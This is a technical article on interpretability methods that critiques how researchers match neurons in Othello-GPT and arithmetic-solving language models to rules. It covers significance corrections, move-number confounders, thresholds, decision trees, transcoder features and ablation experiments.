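| 100 | 0.10 | 4.5% | 730 |
| 600 | 0.04 | 0.0016% | 0.3 |

A fixed cutoff is thus strict for a common rule and very loose for a rare one.

The number of comparisons makes this worse. With 1,036 possible lines and 16,384 neurons, there are about 17 million pairs. If no neuron were related to any line, a conventional significance test at the 5% level would still produce about 850,000 false matches. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of one or more false matches below 5%. With 17 million pairs, a difference must then be about 5.8 standard errors above zero to count as a match. That is a difference of at least 0.24 for a rule with 600 rule-active inputs in the table, and at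 least 0.58 for a rule with 100.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false matches among those reported. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applies it to groups of neurons. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which the p-value is no larger than k × 0.05/m. The first k results count as matches. If 100,000 of the 17 million pairs pass, the largest p-value allowed is about 0.0003. Chance alone would put about 5,000 pairs below that level, which is 5% of the 100,000. The paper notes that the procedure relies on the tests being independent, but the tests here are not independent because neurons in one layer all read the same residual stream.

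A simpler safeguard is to split the games into two sets, select the pairs on one set, and recalculate their differences on the other. A difference that was large by chance will usually shrink on the second set.

These corrections don't help if the difference is real but has nothing to do with what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show responses to human emotions, because the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The paper repeats the mistake on the language model BERT with entirely random weights. An uncorrected analysis of 300 film-review sentences still found internal values that correlated with whether the review was positive. A correction should remove those correlations. However, the paper also describes harder cases, in which an effect is large compared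 with chance but no larger than in a network with random weights.

It therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. This would be informative for Othello-GPT because even an untrained copy receives the latest move as input, so some of its neurons would respond to a disc on F5 by chance and match rules that involve F5. If the untrained copy had nearly as many matches as the trained model, the matches would be weak evidence that the trained model had learned flipping rules. Untrained neurons may have smaller activations, which would make a fixed cutoff of 0.17 harder to pass, so the comparison needs some care.

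### Clock neurons and other confounders

Some neurons in Othello-GPT, which interpretability researchers call clock neurons, depend more on the move number than on which moves the players made. They appear to read the positional encoding, the part of the input that marks each move's place in the sequence. They could help the model because edge and corner squares are rarely legal early in the game and more often legal later.

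Clock neurons can match flipping rules without detecting any flips. Long lines of discs need a fairly full board, so rules about flipping many discs are true mostly late in the game. Suppose a clock neuron outputs −0.1 in the first half of every game and 0.6 in the second, and 90% of the positions where a rule is true fall in the second half. The neuron's mean output when the rule is true is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.53. The other positions divide almost evenly between the two halves, so its mean output there is about 0.25. The difference is about 0.28, so the neuron matches the rule, and more games would only make the result look more certain.

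Comparing positions with the same move number solves this. For each move number t, the researcher calculates the rule-active mean A₁ₜ and the rule-inactive mean A₀ₜ. The matched difference is a weighted average of the differences at each move number:

matched D = Σₜ (nₜ/n)(A₁ₜ − A₀ₜ)

Here nₜ is the number of rule-active inputs at move t and n is the total. For the clock neuron, every term is zero.

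Matching on move number alone would not rule out the neuron that responds to any disc on F5. To rule it out, the comparison should use only positions in which a disc has just landed on F5, some with the trapped line and some without. That neuron's output is the same in both groups, while a neuron that detects the line would still show a difference.

Matching on both conditions requires a lot of data. In 10,000 games a disc lands on F5 at most 10,000 times, or about 170 times per move number, and the rule might be true in only ten of those 170 cases. Grouping neighbouring move numbers helps, and so does generating more games, which takes little compute when the moves are random.

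### What to report instead

Papers should report both averages alongside their difference, and the number of rule-active inputs used to compute A₁. Readers could then easily see that the neuron with averages of 0.90 and 0.60 is positive either way. It is even more useful to report the share of inputs in each class that make the neuron positive, because this directly measures how often it is on. The neuron with averages of 0.32 and −0.02 is positive on 31% of inputs when the rule is true and 0.1% when it is false, so it usually stays off even when the rule is true.

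Histograms for each class show details that these figures leave out, such as two humps or a few extreme values. They should use pre-activations, because a negative activation doesn't show how far below zero its pre-activation was. Gale and colleagues also plotted every input as a separate dot, which makes the overlap between classes visible even when one class is small.

The area under the ROC curve measures the overlap in one number. The curve plots the share of rule-active inputs above a threshold against the share of rule-inactive inputs above it, as the threshold moves from the highest value to the lowest. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen rule-active input has a higher value than a randomly chosen rule-inactive one, with ties counted as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an area of 1 means some threshold separates the classes perfectly.

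Under GELU, the area depends heavily on whether "value" means the activation or the pre-activation. The earlier neuron has pre-activations with μ = −1 and σ = 2 when the rule is true, and μ = −3 and σ = 1 when it is false. The difference between a pre-activation from each class has mean 2 and variance 5, so the area is Φ(2/√5), or 0.81. With activations, numerical integration gives an area of about 0.50, which would suggest that the neuron carries no information about the rule. The area drops because GELU reverses the order of inputs to the left of its minimum. A typical rule-inactive input, at z = −3, has an activation of −0.004, which ranks above the −0.159 of a typical rule-active input at z = −1. If only activations are available, setting the negative ones to zero first raises the area to 0.65.

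The ROC area doesn't show where zero lies. It is 1 for the neuron that outputs 0.90 and 0.60, even though that neuron is always on, and it is also 1 for the weak detector that outputs +0.05 and −0.10. The share of inputs in each class that produce a positive output distinguishes the two neurons.

The ROC area also doesn't depend on how often the rule is true. *Flow Cytometric Single-Cell Identification of Populations in Synthetic Bacterial Communities* describes this as an advantage when classifying bacteria. For neurons it can be a drawback, and the ROC area failed the deleted-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues, as did the mean activation difference. Suppose a rule is true on one input in 1,000, and a neuron is on for 90% of the inputs where the rule is true and 2% of the others. The ROC area computed from the on and off states alone is 0.94. But the rule is false on about 96% of the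 inputs that turn the neuron on, and the neuron's F1 score is 0.08.

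## Thresholds and decision trees for Othello-GPT neurons

A difference in averages doesn't show how often a neuron is on. A more direct method is to choose a threshold, count the neuron as on whenever its activation exceeds it, and use precision, recall and F1 to measure how well those labels match a rule. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, July 2024) used this method on Othello-GPT. Maar's later result was mild evidence against the post's proposal about rule-following neurons.

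### Neurons that detect legal moves

Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that detect legal moves. They call each arrangement of discs that makes a move legal a board pattern. The 1,036 board patterns use the same lines as Maar's flipping rules, but they describe the board before the move instead of after it. Each square that a player can move to has 15 to 18 patterns, any one of which makes the move legal.

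One neuron can cover several patterns, so its rule has the form "at least one of these patterns is on the board". To get a high F1 score, the neuron has to be on whenever any of its patterns is present and off otherwise. Over 60,000 board states, Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99, all in the second half of the network. If a neuron's patterns occur in 6,000 of those states, an F1 of 0.99 allows it to miss 60 of them and turn on wrongly in 60 others. A neuron that responded to only one square of a pattern would make far more mistakes, although it could easily pass a test based on the difference in means.

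The neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 with an F1 above 0.99 cover 75.2% of the patterns. Lowering the cutoff to 0.9 and including neurons for more than one move raises coverage to 90.6%. The maximum possible coverage is 92.7%, because only 960 of the 1,036 patterns can occur.

The 610 neurons exclude those that are active on every move of every game, which would otherwise have scored perfectly for a trivial reason. Whenever a player has a legal move, at least one of the 1,036 patterns is on the board, so a neuron that is always on perfectly detects "any pattern". Lin and colleagues therefore kept only neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal. An always-on neuron fails this test because it is also on in the many positions where that move is illegal.

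The post describes these always-on neurons as having a "non-zero" activation. Nearly every GELU neuron does, so the filter presumably refers to neurons that are always above the threshold. The post doesn't give the threshold's value. The value matters little for a neuron whose activations form two well-separated groups, but without it other researchers can't check how many of the 610 neurons are like that.

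### The same "on" can promote or suppress a move

To see whether the model uses these neurons, Lin and colleagues ablated them one at a time in games that contained their patterns. In layers 3 to 6, ablation lowered the probability of the neuron's move by 1.5% on average and raised the probability of other squares by 0.03%. These neurons mostly promote the move whose patterns they detect. The effect is small, possibly because several neurons detect the same pattern, so losing one matters little.

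In layer 7, the last layer, ablating a neuron raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. These neurons turn on when a move is legal and then lower its probability. Their output weights confirm this, since almost all of them lower the move's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the model suppresses some legal moves because this evens out the probabilities of the legal moves. The training games consist of random legal moves, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. If the three legal moves in a position have logits of 6, 5 and 5, their probabilities are about 58%, 21% and 21%. A neuron that lowers the first logit by 1 makes all three probabilities equal.

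A neuron's activation doesn't show what the neuron does to the output. Two neurons can have the same activations on the same positions but opposite effects, because their output weights point in opposite directions. Even a high F1 score measures only how well a neuron's on and off states match a description of the input.

### How one neuron turns another off

L1N421, the neuron that pushes B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs", shows how a neuron comes to be off. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* developed the rule for when this neuron is on in two steps. The first version mentioned only the move to A4, because L0N260, a layer-0 neuron that responds to A4, supplied much of the input in the first example. L1N421 stayed off after that move in six games, so the paper added a second condition, that B4 and C4 are both occupied.

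The case study then traced how the model checks B4. In the first game, where B4 was occupied, the residual stream entering layer 1 contributed 3.62 to L1N421's pre-activation and the layer's attention contributed −0.08. In a second game, where B4 was empty, the two contributions were 0.79 and −0.31. L0N260 pushed L1N421 up in both games, but in the second game another layer-0 neuron, L0N377, pushed it down by more.

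L0N377 turns on when A4 is played before B4. Three attention heads control it. If B4 was played earlier, they send a large negative signal that keeps L0N377 off, so L1N421 can turn on. If B4 is still empty, they don't send that signal, so L0N377 turns on and L1N421 stays off.

The two contributions in the second game add up to 0.48, yet L1N421 is counted as off in the case study. These figures appear to leave out the neuron's bias, which could bring the total below zero. Alternatively, "fires" could mean something stronger than a positive activation. The discrepancy is small, but it affects what the rule means for the six exceptions, because GELU turns a pre-activation of 0.48 into an output of about 0.33.

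Lin and colleagues took L1N421 as a sign that Othello-GPT computes the board with many local rules that are usually but not always right, which they call a bag of heuristics. They didn't rule out that the model also learned a single compact algorithm. One reader of their post questioned whether looking at neurons can distinguish the two. An ordinary program with a few nested loops would also make many local checks, and if a parallel machine made them all at once, they would look unrelated. On this view, a list of local rules is an algorithm if a short description can generate it.

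The rule "each square, each direction, each number of discs" generates all 1,036 board patterns, so they meet that condition, and the 610 pattern neurons are compatible with either view. L1N421 is harder to fit into such a scheme because it sometimes turns on when it shouldn't, which favours the heuristics.

### Letting a decision tree find the rule

Lin and colleagues had to specify the patterns in advance. In October 2025, Singh and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier post, published a method that finds a rule for each neuron automatically. They fitted a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions in which each answer determines the next question. Each input ends at one of the tree's endpoints, called leaves, which gives the prediction.

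The questions draw on 320 facts about the position. For each of the 64 squares, three facts describe its state (mine, yours or empty), one records whether the latest move was played there, and one records whether that move flipped it. Singh and colleagues trained the trees on 6,000 games. They limited each tree to a depth of four questions, and so to at most 16 leaves, and required at least 50 positions in each leaf. In a test with deeper trees, performance had almost levelled off by 6,000 games.

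These facts come from the true board, but Singh and colleagues also trained trees on probe readings of the model's internal board, and those trees performed similarly. In a separate test, they removed the board directions from the residual stream after layer 5 and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing, so the model doesn't seem to keep a second linear copy of the board there.

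The paper uses binary trees to predict whether a neuron is on and regression trees to predict its activation. It defines "on" differently for each kind of tree.

For binary trees, a neuron is on if its activation is above 10% of the largest activation it reached in the training games. If the largest is 3, the threshold is 0.3. Because the threshold scales with each neuron's maximum, a weak detector that outputs 0.05 when its rule is true and −0.10 otherwise counts as on only when the rule is true. The weakness of this definition is that it depends on one extreme value. If a neuron normally outputs 1.0 when it responds but once reached 12, its threshold is 1.2, and its normal responses count as off.

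Singh and colleagues needed a definition of "on" only after training, to turn their regression trees into rules. They used Otsu's method, an image-processing technique for separating dark pixels from light ones. It tries every way of splitting a sorted list of values in two and keeps the split with the least variance within the groups.

### From leaves to a rule

Take a hypothetical neuron that helps predict the move C0. A regression tree for it might look like this, with the average activation at each leaf:

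```
C0 empty?
  no:  -0.10
  yes: D1 theirs?
    no:  -0.05
    yes: E2 theirs?
      yes: F3 mine?
        yes:  0.80
        no:   0.15
      no:  E2 empty?
        yes:  0.00
        no:   1.20
```

In order, the six values are −0.10, −0.05, 0.00, 0.15, 0.80 and 1.20. For each possible cut, Otsu's method measures how far the values lie from the mean of their own group. With the cut between 0.15 and 0.80, the lower group has a mean of 0 and its squared distances add up to 0.035. The upper group has a mean of 1.00 and its squared distances add up to 0.08. The total is 0.115. The other cuts do much worse, assuming that all leaves contain equally many positions:

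| Cut between | Total squared distance |
|---|---|
| −0.10 and −0.05 | 1.223 |
| −0.05 and 0.00 | 0.948 |
| 0.00 and 0.15 | 0.567 |
| 0.15 and 0.80 | 0.115 |
| 0.80 and 1.20 | 0.547 |

The leaves at 0.80 and 1.20 are therefore on and the rest are off. Each path from the top of the tree to an "on" leaf is a list of conditions joined by AND, and the neuron's rule joins these lists by OR. The path to 1.20 contains "E2 is not theirs" and "E2 is not empty", which together mean that E2 is mine. After this simplification, the neuron is on if

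(C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine) OR (C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is theirs AND F3 is mine)

These are the board patterns for a move to C0 that flips one or two discs along a diagonal. Singh and colleagues also built a tool for searching these rules. A user enters a pattern such as "C0 is blank AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", and the tool returns every neuron whose rule the pattern satisfies.

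A tree limited to four questions cannot separate all the positions in the leaf at 0.15. If F3 is theirs and G4 is mine, a move to C0 flips three discs, and the neuron might respond to that too. Recognising this pattern takes five conditions, so these positions end up in the same leaf as positions where C0 is illegal, and the leaf's average is low. Singh and colleagues list five-condition rules among the patterns their trees can miss.

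Otsu's method also always produces an upper group if the leaves differ at all, which matters when reading "on" literally. The table compares definitions of "on" for four simple neurons, each with one output when a rule is true and another when it is false. The comparison assumes that the tree has put the two cases in separate leaves.

| Output when the rule is true / false | Above zero | Above 10% of maximum | Otsu's method |
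|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.60 | on / on | on / on | on / off |
| 1.00 / 0.08 | on / on | on / off | on / off |
| 0.05 / −0.10 | on / off | on / off | on / off |
| −0.02 / −0.15 | off / off | off / off | on / off |

Under Otsu's method, "on" means high relative to the neuron's other outputs. The last neuron never has a positive output, yet half of its outputs count as on. A rule from a regression tree can therefore correctly describe when an activation is relatively high without showing its sign.

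### How many neurons the trees describe

Singh and colleagues scored each regression tree by R², the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that the tree's predictions explain. In layer 5, R² was above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Layers 5 and 6, which mainly compute legal moves, had the most neurons that simple rules describe well. The count of 913 isn't comparable with the 610 pattern neurons counted in 2024, because the earlier count included only neurons that a single kind of rule described with an F1 above 0.99.

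R² is in one way a harder test than F1, because it also depends on the size of the activation. Suppose a rule is true on 10% of inputs. The neuron outputs 0.5 on half of those, 2.5 on the other half, and 0 whenever the rule is false. A tree that contains only this rule predicts perfectly whether the neuron is on or off, so its F1 is 1. But its R² is 0.67, below the cutoff of 0.7. Some of the other 1,135 neurons in layer 5 may therefore follow a clear on/off rule but vary in strength when on, though others probably have no short rule.

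Singh and colleagues compared decision trees with two simpler methods, both of which scored consistently lower. Lasso predicts the activation as a weighted sum of the same facts, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. RIPPER, an older algorithm, predicts on or off with a list of AND rules that it learns one at a time and then trims.

Lasso scores lower because it adds each condition's contribution separately, whereas a board pattern requires all its conditions at once. If a neuron outputs 1 when three independent conditions hold, each true half the time, and 0 otherwise, the best weighted sum has an R² of only 0.43. A decision tree that splits on the three conditions reaches an R² of 1. RIPPER can express AND rules, so this doesn't explain its lower scores.

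A decision tree can predict a neuron's activation well from facts about the board that the neuron doesn't use, if those facts correlate with ones it does use. Singh and colleagues checked for this by comparing each neuron's input weights with the probe directions for "mine", "theirs", "empty", "flipped" and "just played", and listing the squares that stood out. Of the three methods, trees matched these lists best. This check is useful because the trees learn from activations without using the weights.

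### Replacing neurons and ablating them

Singh and colleagues then tested whether the trees capture the information the rest of the model uses. They took the neurons with an R² above 0.7 and replaced their activations with the trees' predictions, in groups of layers at a time but never in layer 7. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead set the same activations to zero or to their mean, performance dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

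Replacing the neurons with trees could succeed only because the neurons don't matter, and ablating them would show that they matter without supporting any particular rule. Together, the two results indicate that the trees preserve most of what the model uses. However, the trees work from the true board. If an earlier layer represents a disc incorrectly, the error carries over to a real neuron but not to its replacement, so the test may make the trees look better than they are.

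The result is also compatible with the failure of the flipping experiment in Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*. Maar kept a handful of neurons and replaced the rest of the layer with constants. Singh and colleagues left unchanged all the neurons that had no good tree, and these may perform much of the computation.

A finer experiment tested individual patterns. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square patterns that make the move legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column, both equally far from the centre of the board. They randomly assigned one as the target and the other as the control. They then used the search tool to find the neurons for the target pattern and set them to zero in two groups of positions from 500 new games. The first group had the target pattern but not the control, and the second had the reverse.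 If the rules are right, the move should lose more probability in the first group.

| Effect of the ablation | All 60 squares: target | All 60 squares: control | 48 outer squares: target | 48 outer squares: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in the move's logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Drop in its probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Share of cases below 10% of original probability | 0.287 | 0.094 | 0.344 | 0.079 |
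| Share below 5% | 0.191 | 0.062 | 0.239 | 0.040 |
| Share below 1% | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

The effect was larger for the target pattern than for the control on every measure, but the size of the difference varied. On the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block, the move fell below 1% of its original probability ten times as often with the target pattern (0.077 against 0.0076), but its average loss of probability was only twice as large. Results were weaker for the 12 squares next to the starting discs. Singh and colleagues attribute this to more shared behaviour among those squares.

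The control effect doesn't necessarily mean the rules are wrong, because a neuron often responds to several patterns for the same move, as Lin and colleagues found, and the control may be one of them. It is more telling that a move on the outer squares kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases, even with every neuron the tool had found for its pattern set to zero. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other ways of predicting the move that their method misses.

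The analysis avoided relying on the usual accuracy score, which checks whether the moves the model ranks highest are legal. Ablation lowered accuracy on the outer squares by just 0.0016 with the target pattern. In one example, it lowered the logit of the legal move D1 from 8.56 to 4.05. If the other logits stay the same, that makes D1 about 90 times less likely relative to the other moves. But illegal moves had logits of around 2.2, so D1 still ranked above them and the prediction counted as correct.

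Like the 2024 ablations, the tree results show that a good detector may not have the effect its rule suggests. Two of the top detectors of "G2 was flipped" don't push G2 toward the other player. They ranked highly because F1 is higher for neurons that are on only when G2 flips. Finding the neurons that record the flip requires ranking them by what their output weights add to the board reading, which picks out partly different neurons.

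Singh and colleagues also note that a tree of yes/no questions poorly describes a neuron that depends on a continuous quantity. They add that fitting one tree per neuron can miss a rule that several neurons, or neurons and attention heads, carry out jointly.

### Rules for learned features instead of neurons

A neuron might have no short rule because it responds to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. In a UCLA master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (March 2026), Zhang tried to separate such features before fitting decision trees to them.

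Zhang trained a new model, with 6 layers of 512 GELU neurons, on random games of Othello on a 6×6 board. He then trained a transcoder as a substitute for each MLP. Each transcoder has 8,192 units, only a few of which are active at a time. The thesis calls these units neurons, but "features" is clearer because they are not neurons of the original model. A feature outputs its pre-activation if that exceeds a threshold learned for the feature, and exactly zero otherwise. A feature's off state is therefore as exact as a ReLU neuron's, and no one has to choose a cutoff afterwards.

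The trees used about 700 Boolean facts, including the last six moves and the directions of flips, and could apply up to ten yes-or-no tests in a row. The rule for one layer-0 feature is simply that no move so far has been to square 27 or 22. In the game that Zhang examined, the feature was active until a disc was placed on 27.

| Layer | Features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
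| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

Zhang emphasises the decline in the third column and concludes that deeper layers form representations that are hard to describe with simple rules. But the trend depends on the F1 cutoff. At 0.90, layer 5 does better than layers 2, 3 and 4, although Zhang notes that most of these fits come from deep trees that would be hard for a person to read.

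The F1 scores may also be too high, because Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions with the feature on and off. A tree with an F1 of 0.95 on such a sample could score only about 0.28 on ordinary positions if the feature is on in 1% of them.

Zhang also changed features while the model ran. In one position, two layer-0 features represented "the latest move was 32" and "the latest move was 18". One move was legal only if the latest move was 18, and swapping the two features' activations raised its probability from 0.05% to 14.1%. In another test, which fits the 2024 finding about layer 7, setting an active layer-1 feature to zero raised the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%, so the feature was making the prediction worse at that point. All six of his experiments used a single game, so they show that such effects occur but not how common they are.

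Zhang's trees reach F1 scores above 0.99, while he puts the trees of Singh and colleagues at an R² of about 0.8. He takes this difference as evidence that superposition had limited the fit. The two studies differ in too many other ways to support this. Zhang used a smaller board, a different model, more than twice as many facts and deeper trees, and he measured F1 where Singh and colleagues measured R². Fitting the same trees to the 512 raw neurons in each layer of his own model, and scoring both sets of trees on ordinary positions, would isolate the effect of separating the features.

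## Arithmetic neurons: comparing prompts that fit a pattern with prompts that do not

As in Othello, a program can check whether each arithmetic prompt fits a rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used this to match neurons in general-purpose language models with rules about numbers, which they call heuristics. One such rule is that the result lies between 150 and 180, and another is that the second operand leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Like Lin and colleagues with Othello-GPT, they conclude that the models answer arithmetic prompts with a bag of heuristics rather than one general algorithm.

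### The models and the neurons

The prompts have the form "226 − 68 =", with operands from 0 to 300 and no worked examples. Nikankin and colleagues left out prompts whose answer takes more than one token. They tested four models without training them further on arithmetic.

| Model | Neurons | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | gated, SiLU | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
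| Llama 3 70B | gated, SiLU | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | ungated, probably GELU | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | ungated, probably GELU | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The percentages are the models' accuracies. Pythia and GPT-J do well on division partly because the answer to half of those prompts is 0.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the activation function of both Llama models as SwiGLU, the gated form of SiLU, so their neurons can have strongly negative activations. Nikankin and colleagues don't name the function in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, call it a sigmoid, but they probably meant GELU. They use the same symbol for the gate in Llama 3, where "sigmoid" is also wrong.

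Nikankin and colleagues identified important neurons by replacing one activation at a time with its value from a different prompt and measuring how the probabilities of the two answers changed. For each operator in Llama 3 8B, they kept the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers, or 3,200 in total. These neurons make up about 1.5% of each layer, yet mean-ablating the others in those layers left most of the model's arithmetic intact. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it, so the researchers did the matching separately for each operator.

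### Matching a neuron with a pattern

Nikankin and colleagues looked at many activation maps and listed candidate patterns, including ranges of various widths, remainders, and digit patterns such as "1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place". The list also includes equal operands and, for division, small sets of results. Most of these patterns can apply to an operand or to the result.

The test starts with a map of the neuron's activation at the equals sign for every pair of operands. If k prompts fit the pattern, the program takes the k prompts with the highest activations. The score is the share of these that fit the pattern, and a score of at least 0.6 counts as a match.

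Here is a made-up map for addition with operands from 1 to 4:

```
         b=1     b=2     b=3     b=4
a=1    -0.10    0.05    1.10    0.30
a=2    -0.05    0.10    1.40    0.20
a=3    -0.12    0.60    0.50    0.15
a=4    -0.08   -0.02    0.90    0.25
```

Four prompts fit the pattern "b is 3", so k is 4. The four highest activations are 1.40, 1.10, 0.90 and 0.60. The first three are in the column for b = 3 and the last is not, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75 and the neuron matches the pattern. Eight prompts fit "a is even", but only four of the eight highest activations are in those rows, so the score is 4/8 = 0.50 and the neuron does not match that pattern.

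The pattern "b is 3 or 4" also fits eight prompts, and seven of them are among the eight prompts with the highest activations. Its score of 0.88 is higher than the score for "b is 3", even though the activations for b = 4 are all weak. One neuron can match several patterns, and Nikankin and colleagues count all of them.

With this procedure they matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator to at least one pattern. The unmatched neurons they inspected had no clearly identifiable pattern in their maps. The 91% depends on the cutoff of 0.6. They had no correct labels for setting the cutoff, so they estimated false matches and missed matches by hand and chose a compromise between the two.

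The cutoff is also much stricter for some patterns than for others. If a neuron is unrelated to a pattern, its average score equals the fraction of prompts that fit the pattern. That fraction is 0.08 for "the first operand is a multiple of 13", so a score of 0.6 is strong evidence. It is 0.50 for "the first operand is even", so a score of 0.6 is only slightly better than chance.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with an imaginary neuron that is on only for pictures of pets. Every picture that turns it on shows an animal, so checking only those pictures gives "animal" a perfect score. The arithmetic procedure reduces this problem by taking more prompts for a wider pattern, but doesn't remove it, since a pattern that every prompt fits would always score 1.

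### What the ranking leaves out

Both lists contain k prompts, so the score equals the precision, the recall and the F1 score. In effect, the procedure counts the neuron as on for the k prompts with its highest activations. The cutoff therefore changes with the pattern, whereas the thresholds and decision trees for Othello-GPT gave each neuron a single cutoff. In the small map, the prompt 1 + 4 has an activation of 0.30, which counts as off in the test of "b is 3" and as on in the test of "b is 3 or 4". If any positive activation counted as on, the neuron would be on for 11 of the 16 prompts.

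The ranking also doesn't show what the neuron does below the cut, and results from Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest this matters. They fitted the pre-activations of 4,587 influential neurons in GPT-J for all operands a and b from 0 to 99. Each fit is a sum of linear terms and waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, in a, b and a + b. When they put the fitted values into the model and mean-ablated all other neurons, accuracy was about 75% of what the real pre-activations gave under the same ablation.

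Suppose a GELU neuron follows one such wave, with pre-activation 2cos(2π(a − 3)/10):

| Last digit of a | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| 2 or 4 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 0 or 6 | −0.62 | −0.17 |
| 7 or 9 | −1.62 | −0.09 |
| 8 | −2.00 | −0.05 |

The neuron matches "a ends in 3" with a perfect score, but its output is positive for five of the ten last digits, and for 2 and 4 it is more than three quarters of its maximum. A neuron that is on only for 3 would get the same score.

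A neuron whose activation rises steadily with a would also match a range perfectly. If operands run from 0 to 300, its highest activations all occur when a is between 200 and 300, even though its activation doesn't jump at 200.

For patterns in the result, Nikankin and colleagues also calculate how much the neuron's output vector raises the logit of each number. They then multiply the neuron's activation on each prompt by the logit increase for the correct answer, and rank the prompts by this product. The test therefore accounts for both when the neuron is on and how it affects the output.

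This makes it harder to infer a neuron's activations from its result pattern. Suppose a neuron outputs about 0.5 on every prompt, and its output vector raises the logits of 150 to 180 far more than those of other numbers. It would match "the result is between 150 and 180" perfectly, although its activation hardly depends on the result. Selecting influential neurons excludes a neuron whose activation never varies, but not one whose activation varies for reasons other than the result. In a gated neuron, a highly ranked prompt can even have a negative activation, because an activation of −2 times a logit effect of −1 is +2.

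Some neurons clearly respond to the result. For example, the raw map of neuron 12439 in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B shows high activations for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. But the issue may affect many labels, because about 79% of the labels for ordinary written addition concerned the result when *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* applied the same procedure to Llama 3 8B.

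### Ablating the matched neurons

A ranking of activations is only correlational evidence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies this weakness in explanations based on strongly activating examples in general. Nikankin and colleagues therefore also ablated the neurons. For each heuristic, they took 100 prompts that fit the pattern and 100 that did not, all of which the model had answered correctly. They then set every neuron labeled with that heuristic to zero and measured accuracy again.

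For most heuristics, accuracy fell further on the prompts that fit the pattern than on the 100 that did not. The average drop on the fitting prompts was 29 percentage points, from 95% to about 66%. The neurons therefore matter more when their pattern is present, which the ranking alone could not show. These results don't show that the neurons are off when the pattern is absent, because a neuron can have a sizeable activation on a prompt and still be unnecessary for the right answer.

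Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why most answers stayed correct. Some neurons respond to only part of their pattern, and each prompt fits several heuristics, so other heuristics still favor the right answer. Another experiment supports the second reason. For each prompt, they ablated the neurons with the highest scores across all the heuristics the prompt fits. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons from heuristics the prompt does not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined.

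The labels were less useful for explaining mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones fitted more heuristic neurons on average, not fewer as they had expected. The total amount that the neurons added to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower for the wrong ones, as expected, but that total depends on the size of each activation, which a two-valued label does not record.

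*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a measure that could test how much the discarded part matters. The measure is the share of a neuron's total effect that comes from its highest activations, with the effect on each input calculated by setting the neuron to zero. If all inputs matter equally, the top 10% of activations account for 10% of the effect. For an arithmetic neuron, one could calculate the share that comes from the k prompts used in the matching. If those prompts account for nearly all of the effect, treating the neuron as off on other prompts loses little.

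### Heuristics or digits

A match also doesn't show which of several descriptions is right. For example, "the result is a multiple of 5" and "the result ends in 0 or 5" apply to the same prompts. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose that descriptions in terms of digits are closer to what the models compute, and that separate groups of neurons compute the units, tens and hundreds digits.

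They used additions and subtractions of three-digit numbers in which no digit carries or borrows. For each digit position, they grouped the prompts by the pair of digits there. In the units position, for example, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 both belong to the group 7 + 1. They then calculated each neuron's Fisher score:

F = Σ n_c(μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_cσ_c²

Here n_c is the number of prompts in group c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation in that group, and μ is its overall mean. The score is high if the group means differ and activations vary little within each group. It uses every prompt, unlike a ranking of the top k. It doesn't show where zero lies relative to the groups' activations, and neither does the difference in means.

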